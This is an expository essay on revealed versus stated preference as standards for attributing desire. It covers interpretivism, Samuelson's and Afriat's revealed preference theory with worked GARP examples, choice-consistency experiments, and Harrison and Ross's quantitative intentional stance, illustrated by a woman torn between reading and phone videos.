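# Revealed and Stated Preference as Rival Standards for Attributing Desire

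## Desire, preference, choice and report

The main evidence of what a person wants is what the person chooses and what the person says. Observers attribute revealed preferences on the basis of choices and stated preferences on the basis of words, which may be an answer, a rating of importance or an instruction. Choices and words usually agree. When they conflict, some economists and philosophers follow the choice standard, which gives priority to choices, and others follow the report standard, which gives priority to the person's own account.

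Suppose a woman named Ruth says she wants to spend her evenings reading, but she watches two hours of short videos on her phone every night. She isn't lying, and nobody makes her watch. The word "want" covers several things, and in her case they don't all favor the same activity.

One of them is desire, the attitude of wanting something to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates its usual signs with someone who desires tea. She will typically make a cup, feel the urge if she can't have one, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep returning to it and judge it a good idea. Ruth may show most of these signs with reading. She thinks about her novel at work and feels a pang when the evening has gone. She may show them with the videos too, without contradiction, because a desire need not compare two things.

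The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one item above another. People often use the word more loosely, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four uses. Someone may "prefer" what she enjoys more, what she judges better (in some respect or all things considered), what she favours in the way a hiring policy favours a group, or what she picks when she knows she faces the choice. Ruth could enjoy the videos more, minute for minute, judge an evening of reading better all things considered, and still pick up the phone. Two people could then agree on all the facts about Ruth and still disagree about what she "prefers", because they use the word differently.

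A phone log records behaviour, which must be interpreted before it counts as a record of choices. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) distinguishes raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along a certain path, from behaviour described in terms of the agent's intentions, such as signing a check. Ruth's thumb moving on glass is raw behaviour. An observer who says she chose two hours of videos over a book has already assumed, perhaps wrongly, how she saw her options. She may never have weighed videos against a book, and instead decided many times whether to watch one more clip or stop.

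Her report is what she says about her wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences points out that an observer can treat her answer either as one more piece of behaviour, like tapping a screen, or as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

Finally, welfare is how well Ruth's life goes for her, and it may differ from everything above. The same entry sets out three views, on which welfare lies in material conditions, the satisfaction of wishes, or a state of mind such as happiness. If it lies in happiness, the videos might be doing Ruth more good than the novel would, whatever she says. Some of her preferences may not concern her own good at all. For example, she might want to read because she promised a friend an opinion on a manuscript.

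### Three questions

Arguments about people like Ruth tend to run three questions together:

- What makes it true that she wants to read? (the constitutive question)
- What is evidence that she does? (the evidential question)
- Which of her wants should a helper serve? (the normative question)

Theories of desire answer the constitutive question. The most widely held theory says that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Ruth may have that disposition towards reading and a stronger one towards her phone, so that she reads when she is on a train with no signal. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to what appears good, or to where a person's attention keeps going, and each has its own measure of strength. Her log is evidence that she wants the videos more if her stronger desire is the one she would act on, other things being equal,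 but she may want to read more if it is the one whose satisfaction would please her more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire raises a difficulty for any measure that relies on a single sign. Someone's disposition to act for a child's welfare may weaken with a low mood or lack of sleep, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the person cares less about the child when tired. Ruth scrolls at the end of a working day, so tiredness may similarly weaken her disposition to read without changing how much she wants to.

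Economists have often merged the question of what preferences are with the question of what counts as evidence for them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two theses that are both called revealed preference. According to the epistemological thesis, choice behaviour is the only evidence for a theory in economics. According to the ontological thesis, such a theory should treat only choices and patterns of choice as real, which excludes mental states. The epistemological thesis does not imply the ontological one. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. An economist could likewise work from purchase records alone and treat them as evidence of preferences in the buyers' minds. The word "revealed" suggests this view, since behaviour that reveals a preference is presumably evidence of something other than itself.

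Dietrich and List also reject the restriction on evidence. They see no principled reason to exclude verbal reports or physiological data, and they argue that choices routinely have several possible explanations. Ruth's log is consistent with her ranking videos above reading, with her ranking reading higher but being too tired to begin, and with her opening the app each night expecting to stop after one clip. Under each hypothesis, an observer would expect different truthful answers from her and different conduct on a free Saturday morning. There may still be a fact about which hypothesis is correct, even though the log cannot distinguish between them.

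Conversely, someone could hold that preferences are only patterns in what people would choose and still run surveys, believing that people predict their own choices fairly well. This person would treat Ruth's words as evidence of what she would choose, though in her case a poor prediction, and would deny that they describe anything in her mind beyond a tendency to choose.

Neither answer settles what a helper should do. Two friends may agree that Ruth really wants to read, yet one offers to take her phone at nine o'clock while the other thinks an adult should decide for herself how to spend her evenings. A third friend thinks the log shows what she prefers but still reminds her about the book because she asked for reminders. Some philosophers do think that the purpose of attributing preferences bears on what preferences are. In a paper that Dietrich and List discuss, Samir Okasha argues that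 a mentalistic reading of decision theory (the formal theory of rational choice) suits its use in explaining behaviour, while a behaviouristic reading suits its use in prescribing how people should choose. Okasha's view needs a separate argument, since it does not follow from the evidence about any particular chooser.

### Interpretivism

Interpretivists answer the constitutive question by holding that to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpreted as having it, given one's behaviour and circumstances. The evidence for a desire therefore also helps determine whether someone has it. Interpretivists imagine an interpreter who watches someone and assigns her beliefs and desires that together make sense of what she does. The interpreter has to assign both because a desire explains an action only with the help of a belief. For example, reaching for a glass shows a desire for water if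 the person believes that the glass holds water.

Philosophers define interpretivism differently. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, reserves the name for the claim that it is a priori that an ideal interpreter's judgements match the facts about what a person believes and desires. He excludes Lewis, who asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", that is, how the physical facts about a person fix the facts about his mind, rather than how anyone could discover the facts about his mind. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, include Lewis and treat the interpreter as a way of dramatising his question. The wider definition suits the dispute about preference better, since that dispute is partly about what makes attributions of desire true.

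Lewis imagines starting from complete physical knowledge of a man called Karl and no knowledge of his mind. Two of the constraints on a correct interpretation matter most for desire. The Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires attributed to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would spell this out with decision theory, on which Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of anything he could have done. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability Karl gives it. The Principle of Charity requires, roughly, that Karl believe what he ought to believe given the evidence he has had over his life, and desire what he ought to desire, with allowance for the effects of his upbringing.

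A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these constraints work on Ruth. Suppose she values an evening of reading at 10, an evening of videos at 4, and one quick clip followed by reading at 12. Let *p* be the probability, in her own estimate, that she will stop after one clip. Opening the book is worth 10 to her. Opening the app is worth

12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 8*p*,

which exceeds 10 whenever *p* is above 0.75. So a woman who values reading far above videos will open the app if she is confident enough of stopping. Now give her other values: 4 for reading, 10 for videos and 6 for the clip followed by reading. She opens the app whatever she believes about stopping. The tap on the screen is the same in both cases, and so is the evening that follows.

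Charity helps to choose between these packages, but only up to a point. After a hundred evenings on which she did not stop, a reasonable person would no longer put *p* at 0.9, so an interpreter who wants to treat Ruth as reasonable must lower it. Once *p* falls below 0.75, the first set of values no longer rationalises what she does. The interpreter can then conclude that she prefers the videos, or that she prefers reading but is not fully rational, perhaps because of present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes soonest. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that which reading counts as more charitable depends on the interpreter, so charitable interpreters with different desires and evidence of their own would interpret the same person differently. They argue more broadly that existing decision theory does not let an interpreter derive a unique answer from physical facts, because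 it leaves the answer open, does not apply to ordinary agents, or needs information that the interpreter could not have. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the whole mind from physics, but less serious for the modest idea that beliefs and desires have to be assigned jointly.

Ruth's words might break the tie, but only if the interpreter may use them. On most views of desire, whether to use them is a question of method, and an observer who ignores them merely risks missing a fact that doesn't depend on the interpretation. But for an interpretivist, wanting to read consists in being correctly interpreted as wanting to read, so a rule about which behaviour a correct interpretation must fit is part of the account of what wanting is. If that rule excludes speech, her statement can be true only if the rest of her behaviour makes it true.

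Interpretivists disagree about which facts the interpreter starts from. Byrne contrasts two kinds of interpreter. One uses everyday methods and notices whatever ordinary people would think relevant, even reddening ears. The other, described by the philosopher Donald Davidson, is like a scientifically minded visitor to a strange land and begins with facts such as which sounds people make when it rains. Neither may begin with a list of the person's beliefs and desires, because the exercise would then be trivial.

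Lewis compares two methods that give speech different weight. One, adapted from Davidson, begins with what a person's speech shows about his beliefs. The other, which Lewis favours, gives language no special attention at the start and treats speech as more behaviour to rationalise. Ruth's saying "I want to spend my evenings reading" then needs its own explanation, and she might have said it to tell the truth, to impress a friend or to hold herself to a plan. Lewis still thinks that people's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say. He suspects there should be a matching principle for desires, but does not quite see how to state it.

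If Ruth is sincere, an interpreter can conclude that she believes she wants to read, but she may be wrong about that. A principle linking desires to speech would have to specify how far to trust her. An interpreter who gives her words great weight will conclude that she wants to read but has a bad habit of watching, while one who gives them little weight will conclude that she wants to watch and has a flattering picture of herself. Perhaps neither conclusion is the whole truth. Lewis allows that sometimes no interpretation fits every constraint and several compromises do equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

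### The main positions

Behaviourists about preference hold that preferences in economics are just patterns in actual or possible choice. Interpretivists, including Daniel Dennett and, in economics, Don Ross, look for the pattern in an agent's behaviour as a whole. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, cause choices. Hausman, a mentalist, defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything the agent finds relevant to the choice. Others give independent weight to a person's own report. They may mean that the person is the best witness to what she wants, or that her saying what she wants gives a helper a reason to act on it even if she is mistaken.

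## Revealed preference theory: reading preferences off choices

The choice standard owes much of its status to revealed preference theory, which economists developed because they were dissatisfied with the idea of utility. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, that goods give buyers, but nobody could measure it. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson (1970) recalled that by the 1930s this explanation had become circular. When critics asked what utility was, its defenders answered that people would presumably not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction, which Samuelson summarised as "people do what they do".

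By 1938 many economists had stopped trying to measure utility and worked instead with indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that a buyer likes equally well. Samuelson argued in *Economica* that year that this reform had not gone far enough, and he found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" even in the most modern work. If introspection cannot show how utility behaves, he reasoned, many will doubt that it can show the shape of an indifference curve. Anyone can record prices and quantities, so he asked what pattern in them would refute the theory of the maximising consumer.

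If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she has, in Samuelson's term, revealed a preference for the bundle she bought. According to the weak axiom of revealed preference, she will not buy the other bundle when she can afford the first. An observer can check the axiom on as few as two shopping trips, using receipts and a price list.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson was advocating ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. Moscati therefore considers it misleading to see the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to remove utility from economics altogether, as many readers have. Samuelson's own account, given three decades later, fits Moscati's reading fairly well. He says he wanted to find out which refutable claims about prices and quantities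 follow from the assumption that consumers maximise ordinal utility. Deriving such claims gives the assumption some content, and doing so doesn't require rejecting appeals to mental states.

Comparing trips two at a time misses some contradictions. Imagine a shopper who has 2 to spend each day and always buys a kilo of one fruit:

| Day | Apples | Pears | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
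| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | pears |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | plums |

She reveals a preference for apples over pears on Monday, for pears over plums on Tuesday and for plums over apples on Wednesday. No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom. On Tuesday, for example, she could not have afforded a kilo of apples when she bought pears. Yet no single ranking of the fruits fits all three preferences.

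Samuelson suspected that an axiom ruling out such longer loops would complete the theory. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and he left the conjecture out of his article. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His strong axiom states that no chain of revealed preferences between different bundles, however long, leads back to the bundle it started from. Houthakker showed that this axiom implies every restriction that ordinal utility theory places on demand, so an economist could state the whole theory of the consumer in terms of purchases.

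### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerns what a consumer would buy at every possible set of prices, but a real record contains a finite number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem for such records. It relies on a condition that economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it as follows in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Let *x*ₜ be the bundle that someone buys on occasion *t*, and let *p*ₜ·*x* be the cost of a bundle *x* at that day's prices.

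- *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ (revealed preferred) if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ, so that *x*ₛ cost no more than the bundle she bought.
- *x*ₜ P *x*ₛ (strictly revealed preferred) if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ > *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ, so that *x*ₛ cost less.
- GARP holds if there is no sequence of purchases in which *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ and *x*ₖ P *x*₁.

Unlike the strong axiom, GARP allows a shopper who likes two bundles equally to buy one today and the other tomorrow at the same prices and total cost.

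A consumer who maximises utility must satisfy GARP. A utility function assigns each bundle a number, which is higher for bundles she ranks higher. If she always buys the best bundle she can afford, and would always like more of something, then *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ means that *x*ₜ has at least as much utility as *x*ₛ, and *x*ₜ P *x*ₛ means that it has more. A loop with a strict step would therefore give a bundle more utility than itself, which is impossible. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. Whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function that each purchase maximises, given that day's prices and spending. The function can also be concave, which roughly means that extra quantities add less and less utility.

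The requirement that more is better rules out a function that gives every bundle the same number. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that such a function fits any record of purchases, because a person who is indifferent to everything can buy anything.

Now take a shopper who buys two goods. On each of two trips she has 10 to spend.

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
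| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

On the first trip she could have bought (4,2) and had 2 left over, so (2,4) P (4,2). On the second she could have bought (2,4) and had 2 left over, so (4,2) P (2,4). No increasing utility function fits both trips, because it would have to rank each bundle above the other. Her choices may still be reasonable, for example if she had guests on the second evening. Revealed preference theorists assume that her ranking stays the same between trips and does not depend on what else is available, which Amartya Sen disputes.

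GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and Afriat later proposed a way to measure how badly someone fails it. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, one bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost no more than *e* times what she spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest *e* at which the record satisfies GARP. In the example, each comparison holds only if 10*e* is at least 8. When *e* is above 0.8, both preferences are strict and the contradiction remains. At exactly 0.8, the bundle she turned down costs the whole of the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. The index is therefore 0.8, which means her purchases fit some utility function if we assume she may overlook savings of up to a fifth of her budget.

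The index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes. Suppose that on the second trip she had 11 to spend and bought (4,3). On the first trip (4,3) would have cost exactly 10, so (2,4) R (4,3). On the second trip (2,4) would have cost only 8, so (4,3) P (2,4), and GARP fails. But even the smallest reduction in the budgets removes the comparison from the first trip, so GARP holds for every *e* just below 1, and economists report the limit of these values, 1, as the index.

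A different pair of purchases satisfies GARP. At prices (1,2) she buys (4,3), which costs 10, when (3,4) would cost 11. At prices (2,1) she buys (3,4), again for 10, when (4,3) would cost 11. On each trip, the other bundle was beyond her budget, so her choices reveal no preference between the two. Afriat's method produces a utility function that fits both purchases. For quantities *a* and *b*, utility is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*. On the first trip *a* + 2*b* cannot exceed 10, so no affordable bundle has utility above 10, and (4,3) has utility of exactly 10. The same reasoning works for (3,4) on the second trip.

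### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) ran the test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget of points between two accounts at a stated rate of exchange. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the person 25 euro cents for each point earned in it. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12 percent on average to remove a person's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on a stricter test with 50 choices.

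Among the Dutch households, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other differences. Choi and colleagues take the index to reflect a general ability to make good decisions.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in others. The study covered 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and a set of 22 paid choices much like the Dutch ones. The average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' individual scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

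A high score also means little unless careless choices would have scored lower. In the example above, someone who picked a point at random on each of the two budget lines would violate GARP only if both points fell in the third of the line where violations are possible, so they would pass eight times in nine. Adding goods makes the test weaker. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an illustration in which a third good raises the share of possible choices that pass from about 82 to about 95 percent. It also proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Grocery receipts covering hundreds of products may therefore satisfy GARP however the shopper chose.

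Chen and colleagues checked for this by simulating random choices, and few of the simulated scores exceeded 0.9. They then ran a harder test, keeping each person's budgets but shuffling that person's spending shares among them. By the usual statistical standard, 77 percent of participants scored higher on their actual choices than on the shuffled ones in the experiment, but only 23 percent did so in the supermarket. Many of the others may have spent a similar share of their money on meat every month, in which case shuffling would change little. The experiments therefore give the choice standard limited support, since many people choose roughly as if they had a stable ranking when the options are simple and clearly priced.

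### Three meanings of the name

Economists and philosophers use "revealed preference theory" for the thesis about evidence and for the behaviourist thesis about what preferences are. They also use it for the research programme from Samuelson to Afriat and beyond, with its axioms and methods for building utility functions.

The programme requires neither thesis. According to Cozic (2025), its theorems identify the behaviour that a preference-based model implies and show how to recover the model's ingredients from behaviour. A mentalist can use both kinds of result as readily as a behaviourist can. Much of the programme's everyday use is in forecasting. Economists estimate a utility function from choices among some options and use it to predict choices among others, which they can do accurately without settling what a preference is.

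The behaviourist thesis covers only the technical vocabulary of economics. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind. Critics such as Hausman object that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with the chooser's beliefs.

### Economics without psychology

Gul and Pesendorfer defend both the thesis about evidence and the behaviourist thesis in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), written when some economists had begun to draw on psychology and brain scans. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that the content of an economic theory is only what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. They add that an economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some objective.

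Gul and Pesendorfer argue that a model of saving concerns how much people save under various conditions. On their view, its utility function summarises those choices and does not describe a process in the head, so a brain scan that finds no such process cannot refute the model. A review on Econlib (2006) compares such a refutation to a study of cats that supposedly disproves a theorem about prime numbers. Gul and Pesendorfer object to using psychological findings as tests of economic models, but the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes them acknowledging that economists commonly take inspiration for their models from psychology.

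Gul and Pesendorfer's position handles Ruth's case better than one might expect. They can distinguish a preference for videos from being too tired to read, because her choices on a free Saturday morning are as good evidence as her choices on a Tuesday night. They would decline to distinguish the two explanations only if both implied the same choices in every situation she could ever face, because they would hold that economists then have nothing left to disagree about.

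The Econlib reviewer finds the point about separate subjects sensible, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce decision theory to neuroscience. They think this concession does not support a mindless economics, since a mind is not the same thing as a brain. One can explain why a man walked to a café by his taste for coffee and his belief that the café sells it, without mentioning neurons. They also suspect a confusion of "unobservable" with "non-existent". Physicists treated various particles as purely theoretical until better instruments detected them, but the particles had existed all along. This reply is strong against the behaviourist thesis, but it does not refute the more modest advice that economists should judge a model of saving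 mainly by how well it predicts saving.

Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same restraint to policy. They are sceptical of any economic evaluation that goes beyond asking whether an arrangement is Pareto efficient by people's revealed preferences. An arrangement is efficient in this sense if no change would give someone an outcome she would choose over her present one without giving someone else an outcome he would reject. An economist who applies only this test never has to judge whether people are wrong about their own good.

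### Why trust choices over words

Someone who rejects behaviourism may still trust choices more than words, because a person making a choice has something to lose. The shopper who spends her 10 on (2,4) gives up everything else the money could have bought, and a careless answer in the Dutch experiment could cost a participant real euros. People have less to lose when they only describe their preferences. Someone asked about her reading habits may give a flattering answer, and someone who says what she would pay for a new park does not have to pay it, which is one source of hypothetical bias.

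Choices also leave records that do not depend on the wording of a question. Chen and colleagues could track what 6,144 shoppers spent on meat and vegetables over 24 months because the tills had logged every purchase. Few people could accurately report what they spent on vegetables two winters ago, let alone what they would have spent at other prices.

The argument that people prefer what they make sacrifices for is strongest when they make the whole sacrifice at the moment of choosing and know what they are giving up. It is weaker for Ruth, because each further clip takes less than a minute and nobody ever offers her two hours of clips in exchange for an evening's reading. Her log shows that she gave up many short stretches of time, but it contains almost no evidence about whether she would have given up the whole evening's reading at once.

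### What a utility function leaves open

Afriat proved that a consistent record fits a utility function, and usually it fits many. For the shopper who bought (4,3) and (3,4), the function given earlier scores the two bundles equally. Adding 0.5 to 2*a* + *b* before taking the smaller number gives a new function that still explains both purchases but ranks (3,4) higher. Adding the 0.5 to *a* + 2*b* instead gives one that ranks (4,3) higher. Her receipts are equally good evidence for all three rankings. Further purchases would reduce the number of rankings that fit.

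Even if only one ranking fit a complete record of a person's choices, the record would not show that the ranking guided them. Samuelson observed in his lecture that physicists can describe a falling apple as minimising a mathematical quantity, and that nobody concludes from this that the apple deliberates. Similarly, a shopper who splits her money equally between two goods out of habit will buy exactly what she would buy if she were maximising the product of their quantities, *a* times *b*, though she may never have compared two bundles. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices passed the consistency tests were often following simple rules of this kind.

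Sometimes the function ranks highest an option the person has no reason to want. A participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point into the same account each time would earn a perfect index of 1, because her choices maximise a utility function that counts only that account. Yet the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever her account was the more expensive one, the other offered the same chance of a larger payout. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who almost always chose this way. They therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions.

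In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a man who knows what he desires but, through some mental fault or a misplaced rule of thumb, always chooses what he desires least. Suppose he likes cake best, then fruit, then bread. He takes bread whenever it is available, and fruit when the only alternative is cake. His choices are consistent, and they maximise a utility function that ranks bread highest and cake lowest. A helper who judged his desires by his choices would keep bringing him bread, the food he likes least.

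## Revealed preference as a way of interpreting an agent

A man who always takes the food he likes least would probably reveal his real preference in other ways eventually. He might stare at other people's cake, or tell a friend that he is sick of bread. Interpretivists want to use all of this evidence, since what he takes from the table is only part of his behaviour. If nothing he ever did or said suggested that he likes cake best, an interpretivist would deny that he does.

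Economists who take this view build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take what Dennett calls the "intentional stance" towards something is to assume that it has goals and responds to information about how to reach them, and then to ask which goals and beliefs would account for what it does. The economist Glenn Harrison and the philosopher Don Ross, who have developed the idea together, give the example of Carol, who goes to work, in *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*. An observer says that she expects to be paid and prefers the money to a day off. This can be true even if neither the preference nor the belief is a particular state of Carol's brain.

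An attribution of desire can predict behavior correctly and still be false. Suppose an observer expects Carol to go to work because she needs the pay. She has just won the lottery and no longer needs it, but she goes in because she would be ashamed to leave a half-finished project to her successor. The observer knows about neither the lottery nor the shame, and the two gaps in his knowledge cancel out. He will discover his mistake when the project ends and Carol stops coming, or sooner if he notices that she has started nothing new. Harrison and Ross allow that there may be no fact about whether she is finishing the project out of conscientiousness or out of fear for her reputation, even if she certainly prefers to finish.

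Unlike behaviourists, Harrison and Ross don't think that each choice reveals a preference. They accept Hausman's point that attributing preferences requires assumptions about beliefs, and add that attributing beliefs requires assumptions about preferences. But they also deny that preferences are inner states. They think it misleading to say that someone's preference for tea caused her to choose tea, although her past behaviour, which the preference summarises, can help explain what she does next.

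### Agents that need not be people

In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) restates his long-standing argument that Dennett's intentional stance offers the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics. He thinks philosophers can also learn from how economists apply the stance. In *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics*, Ross (2025) adds that most philosophers of cognitive science are coming to accept that observers attribute preferences from outside, and that students would understand revealed preference more easily if their teachers explained this.

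Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, defends economists against the charge that they have a false theory of people by arguing that they are not mainly studying people. Some critics base the charge on psychologists' findings that people change their choices when the wording changes and reverse their plans as time passes. For Ross, an economic agent is anything to which an economist ascribes a utility function, most often a firm or a household. A starfish qualifies because it pursues prey and flees predators sensibly, even though it has no brain. A large firm can follow a strategy that maximises its profits although no employee or computer has worked out that it does.

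Ross requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent. The agent must rank one of any two options above the other or treat them as interchangeable. The ranking can't depend on which option comes first, and an agent that ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* must rank *x* above *z*. When a household breaks these rules, economists usually split it into, say, a husband and a wife with separate utility functions. Someone could split Ruth in the same way, into one agent who plans her evenings and another who spends them.

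This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a discovery about brains refutes a model of demand. Ross cites Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that demand curves slope downward even if no buyer calculates anything, as long as households with smaller budgets consume less. The reply is less help to someone trying to find out what Ruth wants. If economic agents need not be people, an economist can correctly attribute a preference for something that no person wants. Ross himself thinks that economists who advise on policy should care about the welfare of particular people, and for that purpose the utility function has to be a person's.

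Mentalists also doubt whether a pattern in behaviour can explain the behaviour that makes it up. Harrison and Ross answer that if a tax leads many people to the same choice for many private reasons, an economist who studies only that choice can treat them all alike. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* defends the related claim that preferences of this kind can explain behaviour well when many different states of mind would produce the same pattern and the environment is itself an important cause. These conditions suit a study of petrol prices better than they suit Ruth's friends, who want to know her particular reason for picking up the phone.

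### Fitting preferences to noisy choices

People sometimes buy insurance that is bad value for them, so buying a policy does not prove that the buyer preferred to have it. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, reject the "naive" idea that every choice expresses the chooser's aims, and argue that economists need a principled account of mistaken choices. They propose a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance.

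The observer first gives a person a simple task that pays real money, such as a long series of choices between two lotteries with known odds. She fits a statistical model in which he tends to choose the lottery worth more to him but sometimes makes a mistake, and she attributes to him the preferences that best fit his choices. She then works out what someone with those preferences would do in a more complicated task. If he does something else, she counts it as a mistake and calculates how much he lost by it.

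An invented case shows the arithmetic. A woman has 100 and runs a one-in-ten risk of losing 64 of it. Her lottery choices suggest that an amount *x* has a utility to her of √*x*. Without insurance, her expected utility is

0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √36 = 9.6,

which is also the utility of having 92.16 for certain. A policy that covers the whole loss costs 10 and would leave her with a certain 90. If she buys it, the observer records a loss of 2.16, although she bought it freely.

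The verdict depends on which model the observer chose. On rank-dependent utility, a rival to expected utility theory, people may give the better or worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Suppose the woman is a pessimist who squares the chance of the good outcome, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the remaining 0.19 goes to the loss. Going without insurance is now worth

0.81 × √100 + 0.19 × √36 = 9.24,

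or about 85.38 for certain. The same purchase leaves her better off by 4.62.

Harrison and Ross applied the method for a South African investment company. They had 193 university employees choose between 50 pairs of lotteries and then divide 65 rand among eight simulated funds, with payment based on how the funds performed. Much of the work was deciding which model fitted each participant. For participant 22, the rank-dependent model fitted slightly better, but the improvement had a *p*-value of 0.099, so he or she counted as an expected-utility chooser at the usual 5 percent threshold and as a rank-dependent one at 10 percent. Across the group, 57 percent counted as expected-utility choosers at the 5 percent threshold and 50 percent at the 10 percent threshold.

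Some randomly chosen participants also explored an interactive guide to the funds' histories. Their choices came closer to the best portfolio for their estimated preferences, and their average loss was about 57 rand lower than the other participants'. Harrison and Ross ran 500 simulations to allow for errors in their estimates. The difference was in the same direction in all of them and statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 392.

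This result assumes that a person's attitude to risk carries over from lotteries to funds. Someone could instead treat the fund choices as the true guide and count the lottery choices as mistakes. Harrison and Ross prefer the lotteries because they are simpler and so, arguably, a more direct and less noisy measure. They also point out that anyone who allows for mistakes has to assume some stability of this kind.

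A more technical worry concerns the choice of model. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, report a warning from the economist Brian Monroe that a person who looks like an expected-utility chooser may be a rank-dependent chooser whose choices are very noisy. In Monroe's simulations, sorting people into types noticeably changed the estimated gains and losses, affecting their size more than their direction. Later studies have followed his advice and modeled everyone with the rank-dependent model, which includes expected utility as a special case.

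### How the method compares with Lewis's and Davidson's

Lewis thought of decision theory as an orderly statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice. The models that Harrison and Ross fit are versions of that theory, so the three approaches have much in common. They differ in what the interpreter starts with and what she assumes.

| | Lewis | Davidson | Harrison and Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
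| Evidence | All the physical facts about a person | Which sentences a person accepts, and in what circumstances | Paid choices in a simple task |
| Rationality | Beliefs and desires give good reasons for actions and are themselves sensible | The speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right | Choices fit a formal model, apart from errors |
| Speech | More behaviour to explain | The starting point | Relevant in principle, but absent from the estimates |

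Harrison and Ross use narrow evidence to help separate preference from belief. Lewis's interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires together, and in Ruth's case a change in one could make up for a change in the other. An experimenter who displays the odds on a pie chart has settled most of what the participant believes about them, so she can attribute the remaining differences to preference. But part of Lewis's problem remains, because a participant who acts as if a one-in-ten risk were nearly one in five may have misjudged the odds or may simply dread bad luck, and both explanations fit the choices equally well.

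Lewis's charity covers desires as well as beliefs, so he would count a pointless craving against an interpretation. Harrison and Ross are more permissive and usually accept whatever attitudes to risk people have. They are stricter about probabilities, arguing that people who act on distorted odds can expect to end up with less money and nothing else they want in exchange. But they concede that a theorist could write axioms that make such choices reasonable. We can't tell from the data whether the pessimist in the insurance example has a taste or a defect, so an interpreter who wants to call some choices mistakes has to supply her own standard, much as Lewis does.

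Harrison and Ross say that people attribute preferences to make sense of patterns of behaviour "including utterances", but they estimated each person's preferences from lottery choices alone. Speech still mattered to the project. The company commissioned the research because many customers bought funds that suited their stated savings goals, then sold them when prices fell. An observer who didn't know those goals could have concluded that these customers liked selling in a downturn.

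### Can an interpretivist leave out speech?

Talking is a kind of behaviour, so anyone who thinks a person's whole pattern of behaviour determines what she wants needs a reason to leave out what she says.

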